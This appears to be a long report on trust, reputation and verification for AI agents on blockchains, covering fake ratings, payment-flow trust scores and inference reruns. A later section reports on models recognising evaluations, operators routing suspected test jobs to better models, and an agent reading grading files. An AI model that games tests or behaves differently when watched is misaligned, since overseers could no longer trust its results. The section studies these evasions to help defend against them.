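This weakness is well known from airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its users and some people open many wallets to collect more than their share. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) warns that wallets belonging to different customers of a popular exchange can look like one person's, especially if they all use the same few services. Arbitrum, a blockchain project, also treated a shared funder as a warning sign in its published *sybil detection* method, but it used lists of exchange addresses.

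*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) used a stricter procedure. It excluded exchange wallets and counted an address as a confirmed Sybil only if its owner did not appeal or lost the appeal after a manual review. It found 23,240 Sybils among 193,701 addresses, or 12 percent. That figure comes from a different setting, so it doesn't mean that the ERC-8004 figures are too high. But the ERC-8004 reviewers had no chance to appeal, so the 59 to 91 percent figures are best read as the share of reviewers with a common funder.

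The appendices don't estimate how many reviewers the test flagged by mistake. They do describe how some of the groups behaved, and these groups are hard to explain as strangers with the same exchange:

- On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, with 6,295 of them in a single day. This group alone produced about 74 percent of the ratings on that blockchain.
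- On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of just three agents. Of these, 89 percent were perfect scores of 100.
- On Base, 80 wallets each posted ten ratings of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. At the median fee, all 800 ratings would have cost $2.16.

The main test could not flag the Base group, the most obviously artificial of the three, because the money had passed through a smart contract. The researchers found the group by tracing who had operated the contract. The test can therefore miss real Sybils as well as flag honest reviewers.

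Even coordination on this scale isn't always an attempt to cheat. About 73 percent of the BNB Smart Chain group's scores were exactly 70, an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. Among rated agents on Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5 percent of those without a link to a file and 94 percent of those with a valid file and a service. Owners have little reason to promote an empty registration, unless perhaps they hope to sell it.

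Many of the ratings on Base carry tags such as "trustscore" and "contractrisk". These tags would fit a company that automatically assesses every new agent and spreads the work over several wallets. Xiong and colleagues describe the largest groups as more consistent with automated "reputation seeding" than with independent reviews. In either case, the average would mislead a client because it counts one party's opinion many times.

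Only 770 ratings on Base included a proof of payment. The test flagged 713 of them, or 93 percent, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The researchers conclude that a declared proof doesn't show whether a rating is genuine, because reviewers can enter anything in the proof field.

However, another of their appendices reports that 669 of the 770 Base ratings cite a payment that really took place, in all but one case through the escrow of Virtuals' marketplace. Only 57 of the 770 were not flagged, so at least 612 flagged ratings must cite a real payment. The reviewers may have been real customers whose wallets had a common funder, such as a platform, or they may have been one operator hiring itself, and knowing who funded the wallets isn't enough to tell which.

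### What other counts add

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records the state of the first 10,000 agents in April. Operators had registered all of them within eight hours on launch day. The agents had 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and 645 of those ratings (65.8 percent) came from a single address. That address had rated 576 agents, almost always on whether they were online or trustworthy.

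Liu attributes this pattern to automated monitoring and does not judge whether any of the ratings were malicious. One busy address is much less of a problem than 80 short-lived ones, because a client can recognise it and decide how much weight to give its ratings. The dataset still supports the wider finding that few of the early ratings came from ordinary customers. Only 13 of the 197 addresses had rated more than one agent.

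OB-David's forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers Ethereum up to 9 June. About 95 percent of the agents had no reviewer, matching the figure in the Xiong study, and only 35 agents had more than four. Agents rarely rated each other. More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David suspects this is only because activity brings more opportunities for feedback.

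One reply said that agents might also evaluate each other privately, which would make the public ratings incomplete. OB-David agreed that this was possible, and noted that Ethereum's high fees discourage ratings and that Base has many more. But the funding test flags 93 percent of the ratings on Base, so their large number is weak evidence of real customers.

The number of ratings has since grown quickly. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August. Base had 79 percent of the ratings, about ten for each registered agent, while BNB Smart Chain had one for every 20 agents. These totals can't be compared directly with those from May because Jin and colleagues used figures from a public registry service, and some of their counts are lower than the earlier ones even though blockchains don't delete old entries.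 They treated ratings as a sign that people were using the system and did not check how many were fake.

Some of the growth on Base may come from ratings of a single agent. *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, published by the company TrustAgent, reports 374,082 ratings on Base, three-quarters of them about one agent and written by 62 addresses. That would be about 280,000 ratings, more than twice as many as all of Base had in May. TrustAgent has a commercial interest in the problem, so its count needs an independent check. If the count is right, the total number of ratings is almost useless for estimating how many clients use the registry.

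### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, hide agents that fail it from search tools, and give them no reputation.
2. Enforce a unit and range for each tag, as described earlier.
3. Replace the plain average with the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
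4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is impractical at first, show how many ratings have such evidence and how many don't.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for instance with deposits that dishonest reviewers lose or by giving more weight to clients who have paid more.
6. Limit the influence of each person or firm instead of each address, using shared funding or a verified identity to group the addresses.

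The researchers have not built or tested these changes together. Some could be quick to adopt, and the Nuwa project's modified version of the contracts already limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

A median would stop the single huge rating, but it does less against many ordinary ones. A rival would need about 212 zeros to push the translator's median below 90, compared with 17 to move the average. On Base, this raises the cost from 5 cents to 57 cents. For the agent with ten ratings of 80, the median gives no extra protection, because ten more ratings of 100 raise both the median and the average to 90. A better formula therefore has limited use while each new reviewer costs a fraction of a cent.

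The sixth recommendation addresses this, but grouping reviewers by funder would be hard to do fairly. If the filter groups everyone who withdrew money from the same exchange, it might count thousands of honest clients as one. If it exempts exchanges, the translator's operator can fund each of its 200 wallets with a separate withdrawal and pass as 200 customers.

A rival could also use the filter against honest reviewers. The same address works on all three blockchains, so the rival could send a tiny sum on Base to reviewers who had used only Ethereum. The rival would then be their first funder on Base, and the filter might treat them as one group. A verified identity would be harder to abuse this way, but requiring one reduces privacy and limits open entry, as described earlier.

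Other proposals limit influence without first deciding who is fake. In *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments, agents set how much trust they extend to each other. Fake agents can extend any amount of trust to each other, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group. The 200 wallets would have little influence unless honest agents chose to trust some of them. An honest newcomer would also have little influence until others trusted it. A separate draft standard, *ERC-8259*, may add limits on how fast its records can change, along with stakes that a dishonest party would lose.

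Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind ERC-8004 and revised the paper after receiving comments, which they did not publish.

The researchers accept that the designers never offered the plain average as a measure of trust and left others to decide how to weight reviewers. But they object that the services meant to rate the reviewers have not yet appeared, and would have to start from the same unreliable ratings. Companies such as Quicknode and Helixa already calculate their own scores, but a formula can't make up for good evidence that no one recorded. Removing the flagged reviewers leaves 87 percent of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

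## Can payment records make a reputation expensive to fake?

Some systems start with the parties a buyer already deals with and extend trust outwards along records of past payments, instead of averaging everyone's ratings. The operator's 200 wallets then count only if they are connected to someone the manufacturer has reason to trust. Making that connection costs money, but the amount can be small compared with what a thief could steal.

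### How a network limits fake identities

Suppose each link between two parties has a capacity in dollars. The maximum flow from a buyer to a seller is the most that can pass along all the routes between them at once. A single route with links of $50, $10 and $80 can carry only $10.

A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the buyer from the seller. All flow between them has to cross the cut, so it can't exceed the cut's total capacity. *AgentValve* gives an example in which two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to a group of identities that one attacker controls. These two links form a cut, so the honest agents can't lose more than 20 to the whole group, even if the attacker gives the links inside it a capacity of 1,000 each or adds 10,000 more identities.

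In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove applied this idea to online marketplaces in *Bazaar* (unrelated to Coinbase's x402 Bazaar). They were responding to cases such as an eBay user who created 260 accounts, invented good feedback and stole more than $717,000. In their design, each successful sale adds its price to a link between the buyer and the seller. Before a new sale, the marketplace checks whether the maximum flow between the two parties is at least the price. If it isn't, the marketplace can block the sale or require escrow.

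Post and colleagues simulated the system with 90 days of feedback on 8.9 million purchases from eBay's British site. The system wrongly flagged 1.1 to 4.7 percent of good sales, depending on the type of goods, but the simulation left out users with fewer than five transactions. They estimated that the system would have flagged about £165,000 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36 percent of all such sales.

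### Ranking sellers by their customers

eBay's full sales records belong to eBay, but anyone can read payments on a public blockchain. In November 2026, Ramji and colleagues at Circle, the company behind the digital dollars used in most x402 payments, used these records to build a rating system called Anduin. Their 66 million x402 payments, made over 157 days, were worth $6.1 million and went from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers.

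Anduin finds other buyers who have paid the same providers as the client, then checks whom else they have paid. Suppose the client is a purchasing agent that has paid 5 dollars to Glossary, Maria's dictionary service, and 3 dollars to a file converter. Agents for a law firm and a museum have paid both services and have also paid the translator.

| Buyer | Paid to Glossary | Paid to the converter | Paid to the translator |
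|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | $5 | $3 | Nothing yet |
| Law firm's agent | $8 | Nothing | $8 |
| Museum's agent | $1 | $3 | $4 |

Anduin has three rules for turning these payments into a score:

- **Maximum flow:** The purchasing agent's 5 dollars at Glossary can flow through the law firm to the translator, and its 3 dollars at the converter can flow through the museum. The score is 8.
- **Sum:** This rule treats each of the other buyers separately. The law firm contributes 5, because the purchasing agent has spent only 5 at Glossary. The museum contributes 1 through Glossary and 3 through the converter. The score is 9.
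- **Amplified flow:** Two other buyers have paid both Glossary and the translator, so the rule doubles the purchasing agent's link to Glossary to 10. The law firm can now contribute its full 8 and the museum its full 4. The score is 12.

Suppose a swindler sets up a fake translator and 200 wallets. If the wallets pay only the fake translator, it scores zero under all three rules, because no route leads to it from Glossary or the converter. To raise its score, the wallets have to buy something from one of those two. Ramji and colleagues prove that spending m dollars there can raise the score to at most m, however many wallets the swindler uses.

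Under the amplified rule, the swindler would have to spend just over 12 dollars to overtake the real translator. Under the maximum-flow rule, no score can exceed the 8 dollars that the purchasing agent has spent, so the swindler could tie with the translator but not overtake it. But honest providers often reach the same ceiling, and this rule produced ties for 78 percent of the buyers in the researchers' test.

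The swindler does get services for the 12 dollars. If a bad translation service needs dictionary lookups and file conversions anyway, its ordinary business expenses would also improve its score.

### What does first place cost?

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 were suitable for the test, because most made no further payments or didn't try a new provider with at least two earlier customers. They also calculated what an attacker would have to spend to put a fake provider at the top of all 813 buyers' lists. These buyers had spent $41,331 between them.

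| Rule | How often the buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place on all lists | Cost as a share of the buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |

Collaborative filtering, which online shops use for recommendations, here counts how many buyers with a provider in common have also paid the candidate. It predicts choices about as well as amplified flow, which reached 23.6 percent in a version that gave less weight to large payments. However, faking first place costs 23 times as much under amplified flow.

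Usage counts look secure only because a few providers have so many payments. An attacker would have to make 12.8 million transactions to overtake them, and the researchers put the fee at 1.7 cents each. At the quarter of a cent typical of Base, the total would be about $32,000, and the attacker would pay nothing if a facilitator covered the fees. Reaching the top 25 cost only $310 even at the higher fee.

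The 20 percent figure also overstates how well amplified flow protects a large buyer. The largest of the 813 buyers had spent $12,612, and first place on its list cost $291, or 2.3 percent of that. A thief could recover the $291 with one large order. An attacker needed $554 to get into the top 25 on all the lists. First place is worth more than a lower spot in the top 25 because many AI buyers choose the first option they see.

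Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose a single public score for each service instead of a separate list for each buyer. Their system, TraceRank, gives some addresses a starting score based on outside evidence, such as a good trading record. A service's score is its own starting score plus a fraction of its payers' weighted average score. New wallets start at zero, so 10,000 of them can't raise a service's score by themselves.

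However, because the formula uses an average, a rival can lower a service's score by paying the service from fresh wallets. In one of Shi and Joo's examples, 50 reputable users pay a background-check service $5,000 in total. The formula gives small payments more weight per dollar, so if each user paid $100, a rival could halve the boost they gave the service's score with about 23,200 one-cent payments, or $232. The service would keep the $232, but the customers it lost could be worth much more. Shi and Joo report no experiments.

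### Limiting what each payment can lose

*AgentValve*, a design from October 2026, uses trust links to decide whether a payment can go ahead. Suppose the purchasing agent trusts a translation agency for 50 dollars, and the agency trusts the translator for 40. The 30-dollar payment for the manual would work like this:

1. A separate program finds a route from the purchasing agent to the translator. A smart contract checks that every link on it has 30 dollars free, pays the translator and reserves 30 dollars of capacity on both links.
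2. If the purchasing agent gives positive feedback, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link of 30 dollars from the purchasing agent to the translator.
3. If the feedback is neutral or doesn't arrive by the deadline, anyone can have the contract release the capacity without adding a link.
4. If the feedback is negative, both links permanently lose 30 dollars, leaving 20 on the first and 10 on the second.

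The reservation is needed because complaints take time. While the first job is open, the agency's link to the translator has only 10 dollars free, so another client can't send 30 dollars through it. The translator therefore can't collect 20 payments through that link before the first client complains. At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of their links to dishonest agents. Negative feedback doesn't refund the victim, though, because the contract has already paid the translator.

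A dishonest buyer could also abuse the system by hiring sellers through honest agents' links and complaining every time. To get links into the honest part of the network, it first has to pay honest sellers and give them positive feedback. Each dollar spent this way can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents, where H is the maximum number of links in a route. With a maximum of six links, 100 dollars of purchases could destroy up to 500 dollars of trust. This is weak protection, especially since the buyer gets whatever it paid for.

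Real networks may have less trust to destroy, but they can be fragile. *AgentValve* tested a network based on Ethereum transfers between owners of ERC-8004 agents. A buyer in this network destroyed at most 3.6 dollars of trust per dollar on average, but removing the most important 1 percent of links cut off 36 percent of the pairs that previously had a route between them.

Approving a payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in Ethereum fees when the buyer has a direct link to the seller. At the same gas prices, approval through a single route of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56. These fees are affordable for a $30 manual, but even the lowest is four times the typical one-cent x402 payment.

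A bigger problem for now is that most agents have no route to each other. With the most generous limits, the system approved only 50 of 100 test payments on the Ethereum network. All 100 were between owners who already had a route to each other, and only 1.8 percent of possible pairs did. The test also treated every past transfer as a satisfactory purchase. On much denser artificial networks, the system approved nearly all payments, but a new marketplace would have to survive long enough to become that dense.

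### Who has to be honest at the start?

Anduin's security proof assumes that the attacker runs none of the providers the buyer already uses. But the swindler might own a currency-rate service that the purchasing agent once paid a cent. The swindler could then open 1,201 wallets and have each pay one cent to that service and one cent to the fake translator. Under both the sum and amplified rules, each wallet would add a cent to the fake translator's score, bringing it to $12.01.

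That beats the real translator under either rule. The swindler keeps all the money and pays only about 2,400 transaction fees, or 6 dollars at Base's typical rate. The maximum-flow rule would limit the fake translator to one cent, but it was poor at predicting what buyers would choose. A swindler could prepare this attack by offering a useful service very cheaply to as many agents as possible.

AgentValve has a similar weakness in its trust roots, the agents it assumes are honest and uses to create the first links. A dishonest root could vouch for its own fake providers, and a first-time buyer who paid through that root would have little protection. Someone therefore has to choose the roots carefully, even though the marketplace is supposed to work without a central operator.

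AgentValve also lets a new provider get started by paying a non-refundable fee and receiving the same amount of trust from a root, if the root has budgeted for it. With a 30-dollar fee, the translator could take 30-dollar jobs one at a time. A cheat who stole the first 30 dollars would only break even, but an honest translator would also lose its first job's income to the fee.

Post and colleagues offer newcomers two cheaper options. A newcomer can have a friend in the marketplace vouch for them, in which case the friend risks losing trust if the newcomer cheats, or can leave a deposit with the marketplace, refundable for good behavior. Anduin has no entry system of its own. A new buyer gets no ratings until it has paid someone, and a buyer can't see a new provider until someone who shares another provider with that buyer has paid it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with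 a curated list.

### Does a payment show that the work was good?

Anduin uses payments but not complaints. In its data, 51.1 percent of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, and some of those buyers may have left because the service was bad. If the translator takes a client's money and delivers nothing, that payment can raise its score as much as one from a satisfied client.

This also weakens the proof that m dollars can buy a score of at most m. Ramji and colleagues assume that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker, reasoning that such a payment would reflect real service. That assumption fails once a fraudster's first victim pays. The prediction test doesn't help, because it shows which provider a buyer tried next, not whether the buyer was satisfied.

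One improvement would be to count the days on which a buyer paid a provider, because a client who has noticed a fraud is unlikely to come back. With this measure, amplified flow ranked the buyer's actual choice first 25.5 percent of the time, its best result on the full 90 days of data. An attacker could still fake repeat business, but would have to wait. The researchers left this version out of their main cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on the delay.

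Some payments aren't purchases, and Xiong and colleagues point out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of the same digital currency. Anduin reduces this problem by requiring most kinds of payment to involve a known facilitator or seller. This doesn't exclude payments between wallets with a common owner, which Ling and colleagues found in large numbers. Flow-based scores can ignore these payments unless the wallets also have links to the buyer's providers.

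Even without the fake trade, there is too little real trade to use as evidence. Anduin needs shared customers to connect a buyer to a new provider, but when Ling and colleagues compared the customers of the 40 busiest recipients on Base, they found that the typical pair of recipients had none in common.

Ling and colleagues also have some evidence that higher costs discourage fake payments. The largest sustained fall in x402 payments on Base began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging a fee. Some groups of linked wallets were shutting down around the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

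### When an honest seller starts to cheat

Suppose the translator delivers ten good manuals at 30 dollars each in a marketplace that uses Bazaar. Its only links come from these sales and total 300 dollars. It then stops translating but keeps taking orders. Until the first client complains, its record is identical to an honest translator's, so the marketplace cannot detect the fraud.

The marketplace can still limit the damage. Each new order puts some of the translator's 300 dollars of trust on hold, so it can never have more than 300 dollars of undelivered work. Once the clients complain, the translator permanently loses that trust. A request for a 5,000-dollar advance would fail immediately, whereas ten perfect ratings in ERC-8004 would place no limit on what a client could pay. Opening more accounts wouldn't raise the translator's limit, because they would all depend on the same 300 dollars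 of links.

A patient cheat can raise the limit by making more honest sales, which don't have to be difficult or profitable. For example, the cheat could sell $5,000 of gift cards at face value and earn $5,000 of trust at almost no cost. In AgentValve, the cheat could also refund early customers, because a refund doesn't remove the trust that the sale created.

Both systems also depend on clients noticing bad work in time. If the purchasing agent gives positive feedback when the manual arrives, AgentValve adds 30 dollars of trust in a translator that may have written the wrong voltage. The purchasing agent can't change that feedback later. If it gives no feedback, the contract can release the reserved trust after the deadline, and the translator can use it for another job. *AgentValve* suggests different deadlines for different services. A safety manual might need several months, but a dishonest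 buyer could then place an order, never give feedback, and block honest agents' links for that whole period.

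## Can work be checked by running it again or by planting test tasks?

Payment records and ratings depend on clients noticing bad work. A validator that reruns jobs or plants test tasks can catch bad work even when the client doesn't notice it. The validator doesn't have to check every job, as long as the operator can't predict which ones it will choose.

### What a rerun needs

Suppose the operator advertises that its translator uses a certain open model, which anyone can download, but secretly runs a smaller one to save money. A validator could expose this by giving the manual to the advertised model and comparing the translations, but only if the operator has committed in advance to everything that affects the output. Otherwise, the operator could claim that different settings caused any discrepancy.

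Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a system in which each request fixes the following:

- the model and the exact software package that runs it
- the type of GPU, the processor that does the calculations, and the version of its driver
- the input, including digital fingerprints of any documents or tool results that it refers to
- the rule for choosing each word, and the random seed, a starting number that determines all the "random" choices

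The operator then signs a receipt with fingerprints of the request and the output, so it can't substitute a better translation later.

A matching rerun is good evidence that the operator ran the promised model, but not that the translation is right. If that model gets a voltage wrong, the rerun will contain the same mistake. The validator also needs its own copy of the model, which rules out closed commercial models unless their owners cooperate.

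### Why identical runs differ

Two runs of the same model can produce different text even when nobody cheats. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the type of GPU and on how many requests are in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but if two possible next words have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

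*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always took the highest-scoring word. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites another in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. A validator that required identical text would therefore punish honest operators.

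One solution is to remove the variation. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, can now keep the order of addition the same for any batch size. Some differences remain, however. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in production systems when the software processed the same text by another route. Alves and colleagues also fix the type of GPU. All 10,000 of their runs on H100 GPUs matched exactly, but no run on an H100 matched one on an older A100. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gets identical results on different GPUs by rewriting the basic operations to add numbers in one fixed order.

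The other solution is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues feed the operator's finished text to the advertised model, with the same random seed, and check which token (a word or part of a word) the model would have chosen at each point. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens match, and the rest are usually near-ties. Text from a different model deviates more. The method reliably detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to cut costs, within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, which a 40-page manual would provide.

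In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) used trial runs on four types of GPU to set a tolerance for each mathematical operation. Their system raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. They also tried to change the models' answers without exceeding the tolerances, and every attempt failed. With looser limits derived from theory alone, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on a language model succeeded.

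| Source | What must match | Extra cost for the operator | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | Every bit | 1.8% more time | The validator needs the same type of GPU |
| Arun and colleagues | Every bit | About 60% for a small Llama model | Covers only the operations they have rewritten |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Nearly all tokens | None | Can miss small changes when the GPUs differ |
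| Yao and colleagues | Every operation, within a tolerance | 0.3% more time | New types of GPU need new trial runs |

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Rerunning every job in full would at least double the computing bill. Optimistic schemes instead accept a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. According to its post on the Ethereum forum, AgentChain allows 24 hours for challenges, or up to 48 when the network is busy.

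If a challenger's rerun gives a different result, a referee has to decide who is wrong. A smart contract can't run a language model, but it doesn't need to. Both sides started with the same input and ended with different outputs, so at some step they must have agreed on the input and disagreed on the result. Suppose the calculation has 1,024 steps:

1. Each side submits a fingerprint of its intermediate result after step 512.
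2. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement began in the second half. If they differ, it began in the first half.
3. The two sides divide the remaining half in the same way. After ten rounds, only one step is left.
4. The referee works out that step, and the side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

AgentChain divides the calculation into eight parts each round, so 11 rounds are enough for 4 billion steps. Yao and colleagues compare results within their tolerances instead of requiring identical fingerprints. For a long text, they would first find the earliest disputed token and then search the operations that produced it.

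The disputes took 11 to 13 rounds and required the challenger to do extra computing equal to 0.39 to 1.24 passes through the model. Each dispute also used about 2 million units of Ethereum gas, roughly nine times as much as posting a result that nobody challenged. This overhead may be acceptable for a valuable job, but not for a one-cent request.

These checks also require some participants to be honest. In the system of Arun and colleagues, the client hires at least two providers and gets the correct result if at least one of them is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the client gets a wrong result. In the system of Alves and colleagues, anyone can start a dispute, but a committee votes on the outcome, so honest members must hold two-thirds of the committee's stake.

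### Jobs that can't be run twice

All these methods assume that the input stays the same. But the translator might look up a term in Maria's Glossary in the evening, and Maria might correct the entry overnight. An agent that compares prices will find different web pages a day later. An agent that books hotel rooms could book a second room when it is rerun.

An operator can record every web page and tool response and reuse them in the rerun. But *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a list of stored responses isn't enough if the agent makes different requests the second time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) likewise warns that recorded observations become invalid once an agent takes an unrecorded path.

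Replays can also fail when the recording is incomplete. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports that only two of ten replayed agent runs finished. The software had substituted stored responses from the model but not from the tools, so the agents' tool calls still went to the live environment. Even with a complete recording, replaying a stored success message doesn't recreate the file or booking in the outside service, as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) explains, and later steps may depend on that file or booking.

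A validator can still use the recorded inputs to check the model's part of the work, but the operator usually makes the recording and could include a made-up web page. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of outside calls. These logs would be much stronger evidence if the website or tool signed its own responses.

### How often must a validator check?

Suppose the smaller model saves the operator 1 dollar per manual, and failing a check costs it 19 dollars. If a validator checks a random share q of the jobs, a dishonest operator gets the gain g with probability 1 − q and pays the penalty P with probability q. Its expected profit from cheating on one job is:

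(1 − q)g − qP

Cheating loses the operator money on average when q > g / (g + P), where q is the share of jobs checked, g is the gain from cheating undetected and P is the penalty when caught. Here g is 1 dollar and P is 19 dollars, so the validator must check more than 5 percent of jobs. At exactly 5 percent, cheating on 100 manuals would bring the operator, on average, 95 gains of 1 dollar and five penalties of 19 dollars, which cancel out. If the operator kept the dollar it saved even when caught, the threshold would be g / P, or 5.3 percent.

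The calculation assumes that the checks never make mistakes. Yao and colleagues allow for errors, and also let a cheat keep its savings. In their model, the penalty must exceed the amount saved divided by (d − e), where d is the chance of catching a cheat on a given job and e is the chance of penalising an honest operator. If cheating saves 1 dollar and d is 5 percent, the penalty must exceed 20 dollars when there are no false alarms, and 25 dollars when e is 1 percent. If e reaches 5 percent, no penalty deters cheating, because honest operators are penalised as often as cheats. The operator must also be able to pay the penalty, which is one reason for requiring a deposit.

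### Tests hidden among real jobs

When a rerun is impossible, a validator can use a spot-check task, such as a manual that a professional has already translated. An agent that cheats on a random share c of its jobs gets through one test with probability 1 − c and through k tests with probability (1 − c)^k. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − c)^k

If the translator cheats on 10 percent of jobs, 20 tests have an 88 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^20). If it cheats on only 1 percent, the same 20 tests have an 18 percent chance. Raising that to 95 percent would take 299 tests, which would cost nearly 9,000 dollars at 30 dollars each. Hiding a few known passages in real manuals would be cheaper.

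The formula also holds only if cheating always produces a wrong answer. If the smaller model translates 80 percent of the test passages correctly, a test on which the operator cheats exposes the cheating only one time in five. The chance that 20 tests catch an operator who cheats on 10 percent of tasks then falls from 88 to 33 percent. Honest agents make mistakes too, so the validator can't treat one wrong answer as proof of fraud. It has to compare the agent's error rate with that of the advertised model, which takes more tests.

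Above all, the tests have to look like real jobs. If the operator can recognise nine out of ten tests and do those properly, 20 tests again catch it only 18 percent of the time. An operator might recognise a test because the client has no history, or because several translation agents receive the same manual on the same day.

### Can models recognise a test?

Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both. In a random pair with one of each, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model in each closed family did best.

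Open models did less well in another study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), where 24 of 37 beat chance at recognising tests. The best scored 71 percent on the same kind of measure, compared with 82 percent for humans. Once formatting could no longer reveal the answer, the best score fell to 62 percent. Many of the models apparently recognised the style of a test, so test tasks copied from real jobs should be harder to spot.

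A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. When Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of recognition and behaviour, only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1 percent. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test.

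These findings are only slightly reassuring for a marketplace, because an agent's operator can act on signs of a test even if the model wouldn't. The operator could use one model to flag incoming jobs that look like tests and send only those to an expensive model. A model's ability to recognise tests therefore matters more here than its tendency to act on that recognition.

Rerunning finished work avoids this problem because the validator can choose jobs after the operator has delivered them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that checked work from strangers' computers this way. Its validators could check random batches of model output up to 100 times faster than those computers had produced them.

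A planted test also becomes useless once its answer leaks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports an audit of 36 benchmark tasks, 24 of which contained a shortcut to a better score. In four of these, the main weakness was that the agent could access the source of the answers. In *AgentSpy* (2026), a DeepSeek model read the grading files in six tasks, at least once before writing its solution.

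*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes checking for leaks by searching the web for a test's name and a distinctive phrase from it. An operator can run the same search on every incoming job to spot planted tests, and can also compare new jobs with old ones it has kept. Validators therefore need a steady supply of unpublished tests.

### Why validators stop checking

If penalties deter most cheating, validators will rarely find anything. Suppose a validator spends 1 dollar to check each manual and earns 50 dollars for each fraud it finds. Checking is profitable only if more than 2 percent of the manuals are fraudulent. Below that rate, the validator makes more money by approving every manual without reading it, and operators can start cheating again.

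This is the verifier's dilemma. *opML* (2024) models it as a game in which the stable outcome is for operators to cheat some of the time and validators to check some of the time. More expensive checks lead to more cheating. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if validators report only "success" or "fail", no set of rewards can make it stable for both sides to always be honest.

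One response is for the marketplace to plant errors. If it submits false results in just over 2 percent of jobs and pays validators 50 dollars for each one they find, the rewards average just over 1 dollar per job. That covers the 1 dollar cost of a check, so checking is worthwhile even when every operator is honest. In effect, the marketplace pays for all the checking, but only validators who check get the money.

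Penalizing validators for missing a planted error means fewer errors need to be planted. With a 450-dollar penalty, a validator is 500 dollars better off finding a planted error than missing it, so planting errors in just over 0.2 percent of jobs is enough. The rewards then average only about 10 cents per job, so validators would also need a fixed fee to make the work worthwhile.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) raises two practical problems with planting errors. Probably only a few accounts, such as those of the organisation behind the system, would plant them, and validators might learn to check only those accounts. Someone also has to cover the deposits forfeited over planted errors.

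*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a way to test validators without planting false results. It is designed for rollups, which process transactions off the main blockchain and post a short summary on it. At random times, a smart contract requires one validator to supply two numbers that combine to give the summary. A validator that has processed the transactions already has these numbers, and one that fails to answer in time pays a penalty.

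Lee calculates that testing in fewer than 1 percent of rounds, with penalties below $1,000, could keep every validator attentive. The result is from a mathematical model in which all validators are alike. Using the same test for language models would also require reruns to match exactly, because a tiny rounding difference would change the numbers.

### Validators who copy or whom the agent chooses

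Some networks reward validators for agreeing with each other. *PolyLink* (2025) describes one that takes part of a validator's deposit if the validator's score is too far from the median. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025), validators earn more the closer their scores are to a consensus weighted by deposit size. Suppose four of five validators give the manual 100 without reading it, and the fifth finds the wrong voltage and gives it 20. Under the median rule, the only careful validator loses money and has a reason to copy the others next time.

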